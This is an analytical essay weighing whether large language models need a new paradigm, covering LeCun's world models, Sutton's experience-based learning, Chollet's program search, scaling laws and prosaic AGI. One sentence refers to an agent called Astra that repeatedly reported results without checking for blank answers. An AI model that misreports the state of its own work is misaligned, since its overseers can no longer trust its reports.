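If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, about 37% of 100-token answers are free of errors, but only 0.7% of 500-token answers are. With a better model, the same decline happens at longer lengths. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 10,000-token answer would be free of errors about once in 22,000 attempts.

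Premise 2 fails if errors cluster. A model with an average error rate of 1% per token could still write 98% of its 500-token answers without a mistake, if it got half the tokens wrong in the other 2%.

Premise 3 fails if the model can correct its mistakes. Suppose that at each step a model on the right track has a 1% chance of leaving it, and a model on the wrong track has a 20% chance of returning. In the long run, the model is on the right track 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 95% of the time, however long the answer gets. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the argument about compounding errors, but has to assume that adding tokens never brings an answer closer to the correct one. A model that writes a wrong step, corrects it and reaches the right result violates this assumption, provided that we judge the result rather than every word leading to it.

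Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, add that most tokens hardly matter, citing a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If errors occur only at those tokens, at a rate of 1% each, a 500-token answer has 45 risky tokens and is correct 64% of the time. An answer ten times as long would have 450 risky tokens and be correct only 1% of the time, so the decay is slower but still exponential. To avoid exponential decay, they have to assume that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text. That is plausible for a long essay with one central argument, but they admit that they haven't fitted their model to data.

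Correlated errors can also raise the failure rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which each mistake left in the text makes later mistakes more likely, so that the failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t − 1). If q is 0.1% and c is 0.01, the failure rate reaches about 14% by step 500. Those values are only illustrative, but this kind of effect does occur. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that two LLMs predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when the earlier digits were correct. In multiplication, the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so errors in earlier digits shouldn't affect it. The paper suggests that a model that has begun a wrong answer may continue with text that fits a wrong answer.

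LeCun's formula is therefore a fair warning about a model that writes without any check on its work, but we can conclude little from it about a model that gets feedback. Claude Fable 5.2 worked for 30 hours on its computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which must have required a huge number of tokens. It could do this because a proof checker rejects an invalid step, and the model can then try another.

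### How LeCun's replacement works

LeCun also has an argument about data that doesn't depend on the formula. In a July talk reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, which makes about 10^14 bytes, or as much as the text used to train a large LLM. However, children born blind receive only a small part of that and still learn how the world works, so the quantity of data can't be the whole explanation.

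LeCun proposed an alternative in a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), a short summary, lists its three questions: how machines can learn largely by observation, how they can reason in ways that suit gradient-based learning (the small corrections to weights that backpropagation makes possible), and how they can represent plans at several levels of detail. In his design, a perception module estimates the state of the world and a world model predicts how possible actions would change it. A cost module scores the predicted states, an actor looks for the actions with the lowest cost, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. LeCun wants the world model to work at every level of detail in a plan. Somebody planning a trip from New York to Paris, for example, thinks first about the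 airport and the flight, then about finding a taxi, and only at the last moment about how to get out of the chair.

The central part is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun designed to avoid a problem with predicting raw video. Suppose a car is approaching a fork and half of all cars turn left. A network trained to minimize the squared error of each pixel does best by drawing a half-transparent car on both roads, which never happens. Generative models can avoid this blur by picking one future at random, but they still have to draw every leaf on the trees.

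In a JEPA, one network, the encoder, turns each frame of video into a list of numbers called a representation. Another, the predictor, takes this representation and an action and estimates the representation of the next frame, rather than its pixels. Training reduces the difference between this estimate and the representation the encoder produces for that frame. In a video of a car and fluttering leaves, nothing in the earlier frames helps to predict how the leaves will move, so the encoder does better to leave them out and keep the car.

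A network can make perfect predictions without learning anything useful by turning every frame into the same list, which researchers call collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, prevents this by adding one penalty to the training. The method measures the lists along many random directions and penalises the network if the values along any of them don't spread out in a bell curve. Identical lists all land on a single point, so they incur a heavy penalty. The model has 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics chip.

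To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal. It then uses its predictor to test many random sequences of actions, keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, generates similar ones and repeats. Maes and colleagues point out that prediction errors accumulate as these sequences get longer, so they have the system carry out only the first few actions, observe the world again and make a new plan. LeCun's architecture thus has the same fault he finds in LLMs, and it also relies on feedback to correct it.

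### AMI Labs and the results so far

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as chief AI scientist, and started AMI Labs in Paris to build world models. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, and in early June it had about a dozen staff and no product. In September one of its vice-presidents said it was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss product plans (ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026)). So for now, outsiders can judge the company only by its research.

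Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on words come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow. Researchers can test this with captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the ten others that an image network represents most similarly, do the same for the captions with a text network, and count how many of the ten match. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text JEPA with 109 million weights that scored 0.184, or nearly two matches in ten on average. The best LLM they tested, with 72 billion weights, scored 0.154.

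They attribute this to the choice of training pairs. A JEPA learns by making the representations of two related inputs agree. Two captions of one scene have only the scene in common, so the network has to represent the scene. The beginning and continuation of a document also share a writer's style and vocabulary, so the network uses some of its capacity to represent those. The JEPA needed 21.6 million samples to match what next-token prediction achieved with 900 million from the same collection of texts.

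This is strong evidence that next-token prediction wastes data, at least for this purpose. One objection is that the training texts came from web images, which makes it easier for the network to match pictures. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) largely answers this objection, since a text JEPA of the same size trained on Wikipedia did better than every LLM tested, up to 284 billion weights. But a good match with an image network doesn't prove ability, and nobody has shown that these small models can reason or plan. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that next-token prediction is a kind of JEPA with badly chosen pairs. If so, LeCun's approach is closer to an LLM than calling LLMs a dead end suggests, and changing the training pairs might be enough to get from one to the other.

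The work on action comes mostly from other laboratories. Planning with representations has a clear advantage in speed. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), an earlier Meta model that planned this way needed about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable system that generated pixels needed about four minutes. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) raised the average success rate on ten simulated tasks to 93.5%, from 50.9% for LeWorldModel, by also training the network on recorded actions so that the search for a plan starts from sensible candidates. On four of the harder tasks, with the goal 100 steps away, success fell to 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel.

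Bai (2026), a hobbyist, ran into the same difficulty in *LeMario*. He trained a JEPA on Super Mario Bros., and it predicted the next five steps well, even in episodes it hadn't trained on. It could bring Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal. But it couldn't reliably get him over the first big obstacle, because a picture of a distant goal gives little guidance on how to get there. LeCun's levels of planning should solve this problem, but none of these systems has them yet.

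LeCun's prediction that generative models of the world will fail has not come true so far. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that generates pixels, producing up to a minute of high-resolution video with exact camera control, and that improves with more computing power. But convincing video can show the wrong outcome of an action. In an example from *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model given the same starting picture and movements as a real robot shows the robot picking up a piece of fruit, while the real robot fails to grasp it.

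### Driverless cars and household robots

LeCun often says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher the first time they are asked. No machine can do either, and he takes this as evidence that the present approach is missing something basic.

LeCun's driving example is now partly out of date. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in several American cities. Its cars rely on neural networks, laser sensors and detailed maps, and staff can advise a car remotely when it has trouble. Waymo built the service without a new paradigm, but it took well over a decade and millions of miles of driving, so LeCun's point about the speed of learning still holds. The cars also drive only in areas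 the company has prepared, whereas a teenager with a licence can drive in a town she has never seen.

The evidence from household robots supports him better. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and planned to have human operators control it remotely for chores it hadn't learned. The best public measurements from late 2026 come from a robot arm in a laboratory. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's largest JEPA predictor, with 8 billion weights, on recordings of 12 kinds of robot. When the model was given only a picture of the finished task, the arm grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and put it in the right place in 27%.

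Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a rival that takes written instructions and belongs to a family of robot models that grew out of LLMs. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts but 0% of lifting attempts. They suspect it failed at lifting because words like "lift" are rare in its robot training data. If they are right, this is a good example of brittleness, since a robot has to lift an object to pick it up and move it. Neither model is close to reliable, and the comparison between them isn't exact, because they got their goals in different forms and π0.5 had extra training on this type of robot.

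RoboJEPA improves predictably with more training compute. In simulation, moving the arm to a target took about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training, getting it around an obstacle took about 10^21, and pushing an object to a target took about 10^22. The gains on the harder tasks appeared only after Zholus and colleagues trained the model on its own forecasts ten steps ahead instead of two. So the researchers closest to LeCun's approach are making progress by scaling, as LLM companies did, and they changed the training method where scaling alone wasn't enough.

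RoboJEPA trained on 15,022 hours of video, close to the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake, and its encoder had already learned from a great deal of other video. Yet a four-year-old can pick up a cup. Either JEPAs are also missing something, or the child benefits from what evolution built in and from having moved her own hands for all those hours, which is the part that interests Sutton.

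### Sutton's objection to learning without goals

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and the author of "The Bitter Lesson", which defenders of scaling like to cite. He nevertheless thinks that LLMs are a dead end. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in the world.
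2. An LLM's training target is the next token, and predicting it doesn't change anything in the world, so it is not a goal.
3. Without a goal, there is no fact about whether one reply was better than another.
4. So an LLM in use has nothing to learn from, and it doesn't learn.

Suppose an LLM recommends a restaurant and the customer finds it closed. She may complain and the LLM may apologise, but its weights don't change. A reinforcement learning system would have stored an estimate of how good the recommendation was, say 0.8. If the actual outcome scores 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72.

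Sutton's best-known technical contribution, temporal-difference learning, lets a system do this before the final outcome is known. For example, a chess program might value its position at 0.6, make a move, and value the new position at 0.4 after its opponent replies. The drop suggests that 0.6 was too high, so the program can lower that estimate to 0.58 immediately, without waiting for the game to end. A system that learns this way can keep learning all the time, even if nobody tells it whether its answers are right.

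David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, joined Sutton in 2025 to write "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that AI has learned most of what it can from imitating people, because people can't supply examples of what nobody knows yet. They want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of a series of short conversations. The agents should use sensors and instruments as well as text, get their rewards from the world, and be free to reason in ways that don't resemble human language. For example, a health agent might track someone's sleep, heart rate and exercise for a year and learn which advice works for her. She would set the goal, and her complaints about the results would change how the system combined those measurements into a reward.

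Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated about 100 million more, learning from the ones that a checker accepted. In 2024 it helped earn the equivalent of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the approach. But nobody has yet shown an agent that operates in the world for a year and becomes generally more capable from the experience.

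An obvious objection to Sutton is that LLMs now learn by reinforcement too. A model that gets a reward for a correct solution has a goal in his sense, at least during training, and premise 2 is no longer true of it. Sutton replied in the interview that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of an axiom by itself but has to learn from experience what will happen in a restaurant. The distinction is reasonable, but it applies to fewer tasks every year. Coding agents, for example, now get rewards from running programs, and those rewards don't depend on what a person would have written.

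Sutton thinks machines should start by learning through trial and error, because animals learn that way and hardly ever by imitation. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in October 2025 that a newborn zebra can run within an hour or so, obviously without having learned to by trial and error since birth. He thinks evolution supplied most of this ability, and he sees training on human text as a crude substitute for evolution that gives the system something to build on. The history of training models to reason supports Karpathy, because reward was of little use for mathematics until researchers applied it to networks that had already learned from human text.

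### Frozen weights and continual learning

Sutton's complaint that LLMs don't learn after release is much harder to answer. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that animals learn over periods from seconds to years, whereas an LLM goes through one long training phase and its weights don't change once it is in use. They add that further training tends to damage what the model had already learned.

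Training a neural network on a new task can make it worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a very small network outputs ax + by, and it has learned to output 1 when x and y are both 1, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. Now we train it to output 0 when x is 1 and y is 0. Only a affects this output, so training lowers a to 0 and leaves b alone. The network now does the new task perfectly, but it outputs 0.5 instead of 1 on the old one. If we had trained it on both tasks together, it would have reached a = 0 and b = 1, which work for both. Training on old and new tasks together works in general, but an LLM would have to go back over a good part of its enormous training set each time it learned something.

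Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each to tell two types of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a network without inner layers. They prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random weights. That is a modest change to backpropagation, which suggests that at least this part of the problem doesn't need a new paradigm.

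The systems of 2026 mostly rely on the harness to keep notes instead of changing the weights. A coding agent keeps a file about the project and reads it at the start of each session. When a conversation gets too long, the model replaces the older part with a summary. Some harnesses also store past work and search it when a similar task comes up. These methods can make a large difference, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzle games.

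For facts and explicit rules, notes are a good substitute for memory and in some ways better, because people can read, correct and delete them. A note to check for blank answers before reporting results would probably have stopped Astra from repeating its mistake. Frozen weights also have a safety advantage, because customers use the same model the company tested.

Notes work much less well for skills. In a 2025 essay, Patel illustrated this with a saxophone teacher who gives each student one try, then sends that student away and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No instructions would let anyone play well on the first try. Much of what an employee learns in six months is also hard to pass on this way. For example, she gets a sense of which errors matter to her boss, but she couldn't write it all down.

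A defender of LLMs can say that they start with far more skill than the saxophone student, so good notes help them more. Companies also train new models every few months, partly on tasks where the old ones did badly, so models improve from one version to the next even if no single model learns. But this process is slow and unlikely to include the lessons of one particular office. A fair test would be to give a new employee and a model with good notes the same job for six months and see which improved more. Epoch AI's office trials tested single tasks, so they didn't measure improvement over time.

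If the model did badly on such a test, companies could still try to train a small set of extra weights for each customer without changing the main network. That would probably be an extension of the present paradigm, since it keeps a separate training phase.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet thinks researchers have been wrong to measure intelligence by skill at tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that such skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, but when the public could play against it, some teams found ways to beat it within days.

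He defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". For a single task and a single course of training, his formula comes down to

contribution to intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't provide. Priors are the share the system had from the start, and experience is the amount of relevant information it received while learning. A system's score on a task is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, and the full definition takes a weighted average of these scores over many tasks. Suppose two systems master the same game and play it equally well, and both have a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, while the other needs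 1.4 and scores 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. By this measure, the first is five times as intelligent as the second.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because they depend on the length of the shortest program for a task, which no general method can find. Chollet therefore designed the ARC puzzles as a practical test. They require only basic facts that small children know, such as that objects persist and can be counted, so that people and machines start with roughly the same prior knowledge.

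A serious difficulty with Chollet's definition is that it doesn't specify whether an LLM's training counts as experience or as priors, meaning what the system starts with. The choice matters because priors in the formula can't exceed 1, since a system can't start with more than the whole solution, while experience has no limit, since a slow learner may need the same information over and over. If we count training as experience, an LLM is a very inefficient learner. If we count it as priors, as we do with human evolution, an LLM that works out a new game in fewer moves than most people is a very efficient one. The first seems fairer for judging the training method, and the second for judging what the finished system can do.

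### Chollet's case for program search

Chollet argues that machines lack the ability to put together a new method on the spot. In his account, a trained network fits a smooth curve through its examples, which works well for cases between them and badly for cases outside them. By contrast, someone who sees three short lists sorted into order can write a program that correctly sorts a list of any length.

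The difficulty is finding the program. With 100 basic operations, there are 100^5, or ten billion, programs that are five operations long. Chollet wants a neural network to suggest which operations to try. If it can narrow the choice to ten plausible operations at each step, only 100,000 programs are left, which a computer can test. The system would then save useful pieces of programs in a library and reuse them in later tasks, so it would keep learning without changing its network's weights. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop started a company, Ndea, to build this.

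Other people have made the approach work. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. This solved about half of a set of public ARC puzzles. The LLM itself wrote the programs, as in the ARC-AGI-2 contest entry.

An LLM may search for programs without writing any code. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that he thought OpenAI's o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language, and he called it a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. A chain of reasoning such as "find the largest shape, then copy its colour" is a kind of program. If Chollet was right about o3, then LLM companies had developed a form of program search by adding reward to next-token prediction, and the change he wanted was already happening within the approach he criticised.

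Chollet has been much harsher about the industry. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his 2024 charge that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He argued that OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their best research and had drawn nearly everyone into working on LLMs. The complaint about publishing is fair. The complaint about LLMs assumes that the neglected ideas would have done better. The best systems for his own puzzles are evidence against that, since many of them depend on the LLMs that this investment produced. His preferred form of program search could still prove cheaper and need less data.

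### What each would accept as the new paradigm

| | The new paradigm would be | Nearest thing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A machine that learns mostly by observing the world, predicts the results of its actions as representations, and plans with them at several levels | Robot arms that plan with a JEPA at one level and succeed in 27% to 67% of simple tasks |
| Sutton | An agent with goals of its own that learns from the results of its actions for as long as it runs | LLMs trained by reward on tasks a computer can check, with weights that stay fixed afterwards |
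| Chollet | A system that builds a new program for an unfamiliar task from about as few examples as a person needs, and keeps the useful parts | LLM agents that write and test programs, with no lasting library of their own unless the harness keeps one |

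## The view that no new paradigm is needed

Many LLM developers think none of these changes is necessary. OpenAI's chief scientist gives a short version of their view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He grants that modern AI looks from a distance like ordinary software, with a different technique for each ability. But he thinks these techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, the charge that present programs are assemblies of engineering devices applies only to their outer layers.

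This view has a strict and a loose form. In the strict form, companies only have to scale up their existing systems. The loose form also allows additions, such as training in reasoning, as long as nobody has to discover anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. The loose form is much easier to defend, although the most famous arguments are about scaling.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually outperform methods that rely on human knowledge. He argues that computing power keeps getting cheaper, but a typical research project is too short to benefit, so researchers work as if the supply were fixed and improve their programs by building in what people know about the subject. This helps at first but later levels off, while general methods keep improving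 as computing power grows.

Sutton gives four cases. The program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, and researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game objected that people didn't play that way. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models that did much more calculation beat methods based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton concludes that people should build in only the methods for finding things out, and that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

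The lesson is partly a matter of degree. Sutton admits that vision networks still have convolution built in, which assumes that a pattern is worth detecting wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton also writes that breakthroughs eventually come from "an opposing approach", so the essay doesn't defend whichever method is currently ahead. He wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". An LLM trained on human text contains much of what people have discovered, which helps explain why he doesn't think LLMs are enough. Defenders of scaling can answer that nobody wrote this knowledge in by hand, and that predicting text is itself a general method of learning. The essay supports them only if LLMs are an example of the general method, which Sutton thinks they are not.

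### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are the quantitative case for larger models. Companies first train an LLM to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure how well it predicts by its loss. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 1/2 and 2.30 if it was 1/10, so a lower loss means better prediction. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text.

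In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to work out how best to spend a given amount of computing power. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens, they arrived at

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

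The 1.69 is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor, which would not be zero because nobody's next word is fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss, 0.251, came from too little text, and making Gopher infinitely large would have reduced the loss by only 0.052. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore built Chinchilla with a quarter as many weights, 70 billion, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens using about the same computing power. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

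The earlier law had therefore misled the field. Under that law, a company with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Their formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Halving the second term takes about 8 times as many weights and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text, so halving both takes over 90 times the computing power.

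Researchers still use this type of formula, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, but they trust it less for distant forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse the further the computing power exceeds that of the models used to fit it. The regularity itself seems real. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found it in models with as few as 4 million weights when they tuned the training settings thoroughly. They saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, but got an accurate one with 256. They still warn that small errors build up as the curve is extended.

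Recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Ilya Sutskever had said in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Two years later, the loss was still falling, at least on code. This is weaker evidence for the strict form of the view, since better training methods, as well as larger models, could have made the loss fall faster.

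### Predicting abilities from loss

A falling loss doesn't show which abilities a model will gain, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication, and a model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 1% to 90%. The model has learned to multiply, but its loss falls by about 4.5 on those tokens and only 0.00045 overall. A slightly better imitation of newspaper style could lower the overall loss by more.

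Steady improvement can also look like a sudden jump. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who tests only the final answer could conclude that the ability is missing and then be surprised when it appears.

Some abilities don't improve as loss falls. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects, but worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses match, even if their designs differ. Loss can therefore be a good way to compare two designs without reliably predicting what either will be able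 to do. This means that falling loss doesn't refute a critic who names a particular missing ability, such as learning on the job.

### Prosaic AGI

The looser form of the view got its name in November 2016, when Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), wrote about "prosaic" AGI. He meant a system that can replicate human behaviour, built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He thought a large neural network might reproduce the quick, intuitive part of human thinking, and that simple mechanisms such as short-term and long-term memory might supply the rest. This description, written before the transformer existed, roughly fits an LLM in a harness.

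Christiano gave this outcome a probability of more than 10%, without claiming that it was the most likely, and argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on it anyway. If AGI came from known methods, it might come soon, leaving little time to prepare, so work done in advance would matter more. Researchers could also start immediately, because they already had systems to study. And if AGI turned out to need new ideas, it would probably still use many of the old techniques, so the work wouldn't be wasted. Some researchers thought that a prosaic AGI would be impossible to align without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He replied that this would be extremely important to know, and that the way to find out was to try to align one.

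Much alignment research has followed this advice. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* describes this research as relatively concrete work that tests proposals on existing systems. One example it gives is preference learning, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Companies used a version of this to turn text predictors into chatbots. The approach's popularity is not independent evidence that AGI needs no new paradigm, because Christiano's argument would justify the approach even if prosaic AGI were fairly unlikely.

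The definition also depends on when it is applied. Any technique becomes ordinary after a few years of use, so a defender could call every past discovery prosaic in hindsight. To make a falsifiable claim, the defender has to fix a date and say that the methods known by then are enough.

### Limits that additions overcame

Defenders of present methods often argue that newer models have overcome limits their critics described. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that LLMs cannot plan by themselves. In one of their tests, a model must rearrange stacks of blocks using only legal moves, and the best LLM solved 62.6% of the problems. That September they gave the test to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved 97.8%. When they disguised the problems by replacing the words for the moves with unrelated ones, o1-preview solved 52.8%, whereas the LLMs had solved fewer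 than 5%.

Chollet's first set of ARC puzzles, from 2019, is another case. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024, and o3 solved 75.7% in December of that year. A third case is LeCun's 2023 argument that errors must accumulate in long answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the evaluation organisation METR found Claude Mythos Preview able to work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure.

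In each case, developers kept the transformer and its pretraining and added something: reward for good reasoning, more computing power per answer, or tools and feedback. This record is a good reason to doubt anyone who calls a current failure fundamental without giving a mechanism. It is a weaker reason to think that every failure will be fixed this way, because it includes only the limits that have been overcome. LLMs still don't retain what they learn from their work, and robots still learn household tasks far more slowly than children do.

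It can also be hard to tell whether models have overcome a limit. One example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises studies in which GPT-4 models did as well as people or better on most of a set of standard tests, and another in which scores dropped substantially after researchers reworded the questions.

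Bakshi, a lawyer, also argues in general terms that additions will never be enough. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that those at one level can't be reduced to those at another. He infers that no single advance in design, and no amount of scaling alone, can produce AGI. This inference seems too quick, because one process can meet requirements that belong to different sciences. Natural selection, for example, is a single process, and it produced creatures who invented law and markets.

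### Whether the additions were the shift

Critics can reasonably reply to this record that the additions were the new paradigm. Kambhampati and colleagues described o1-preview as a new kind of model, a "large reasoning model", so they could accept its score without giving up their claims about LLMs.

The best evidence for the reply is that reasoning training raised models' ability without improving their prediction. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, which is worse for the strict form of the view. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts the point. His *Measuring model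 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

Progress sped up at about the same time. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before those models came out, and says only that the two roughly coincide.

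These figures refute the claim that enlarging models was enough. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's claim that reinforcement learning harnesses what prediction has already produced, since reward was of little use for mathematical reasoning until networks had learned from text. A better objection to Pachocki is that reinforcement learning needs so much special preparation. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, each a set of tasks with a way to reward success. If every new ability needed its own environments, the method would start to resemble the expert systems of the 1980s, which improved one rule at a time. The resemblance is superficial if training in some environments also improves performance on tasks that none of them covers.

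Whether reasoning training counts as a paradigm shift is partly a matter of wording, but either answer weakens the argument that machine intelligence is far off. If it wasn't a shift, the field has overcome several supposedly fundamental limits without one, which counts against step 3. If it was, a shift came less than two years after ChatGPT and used decades-old ideas, which counts against the assumption in step 4 that new paradigms come slowly. The next shift may be harder, but a critic who claims this needs a separate argument about what is missing and why known methods won't supply it.

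### The claim that LLMs already qualify

Chen, Belkin and their two co-authors at the University of California San Diego go further in their *Nature* comment of February 2026. Their argument that LLMs already qualify runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means competence in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within them.
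2. Clear cases, above all individual people, fix how much is sufficient.
3. No individual person is perfect, masters every subject or makes revolutionary discoveries on demand, so general intelligence doesn't require these things.
4. The best LLMs have as much breadth and depth as we accept in people.
5. So the best LLMs have general intelligence.

In Johnson's account for their university, the four reply to several objections. To the objection that LLMs present falsehoods as facts, they answer that people have false memories and biases and we still call them intelligent. They answer the objection that LLMs lack bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also complain that companies demand perfect reliability or instant learning because these would be profitable, and then treat them as part of intelligence.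 This complaint has some merit, but the standard in Epoch AI's office trials was only work a manager would accept, and the models still fell short.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues against inferring intelligence from behaviour. He calls the assumption behind this inference functionalism, the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argues that using language to test LLMs for intelligence is circular, because engineers designed them to produce the language we take as a sign of thought. An LLM that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but concluding that it does know the law requires a further inference.

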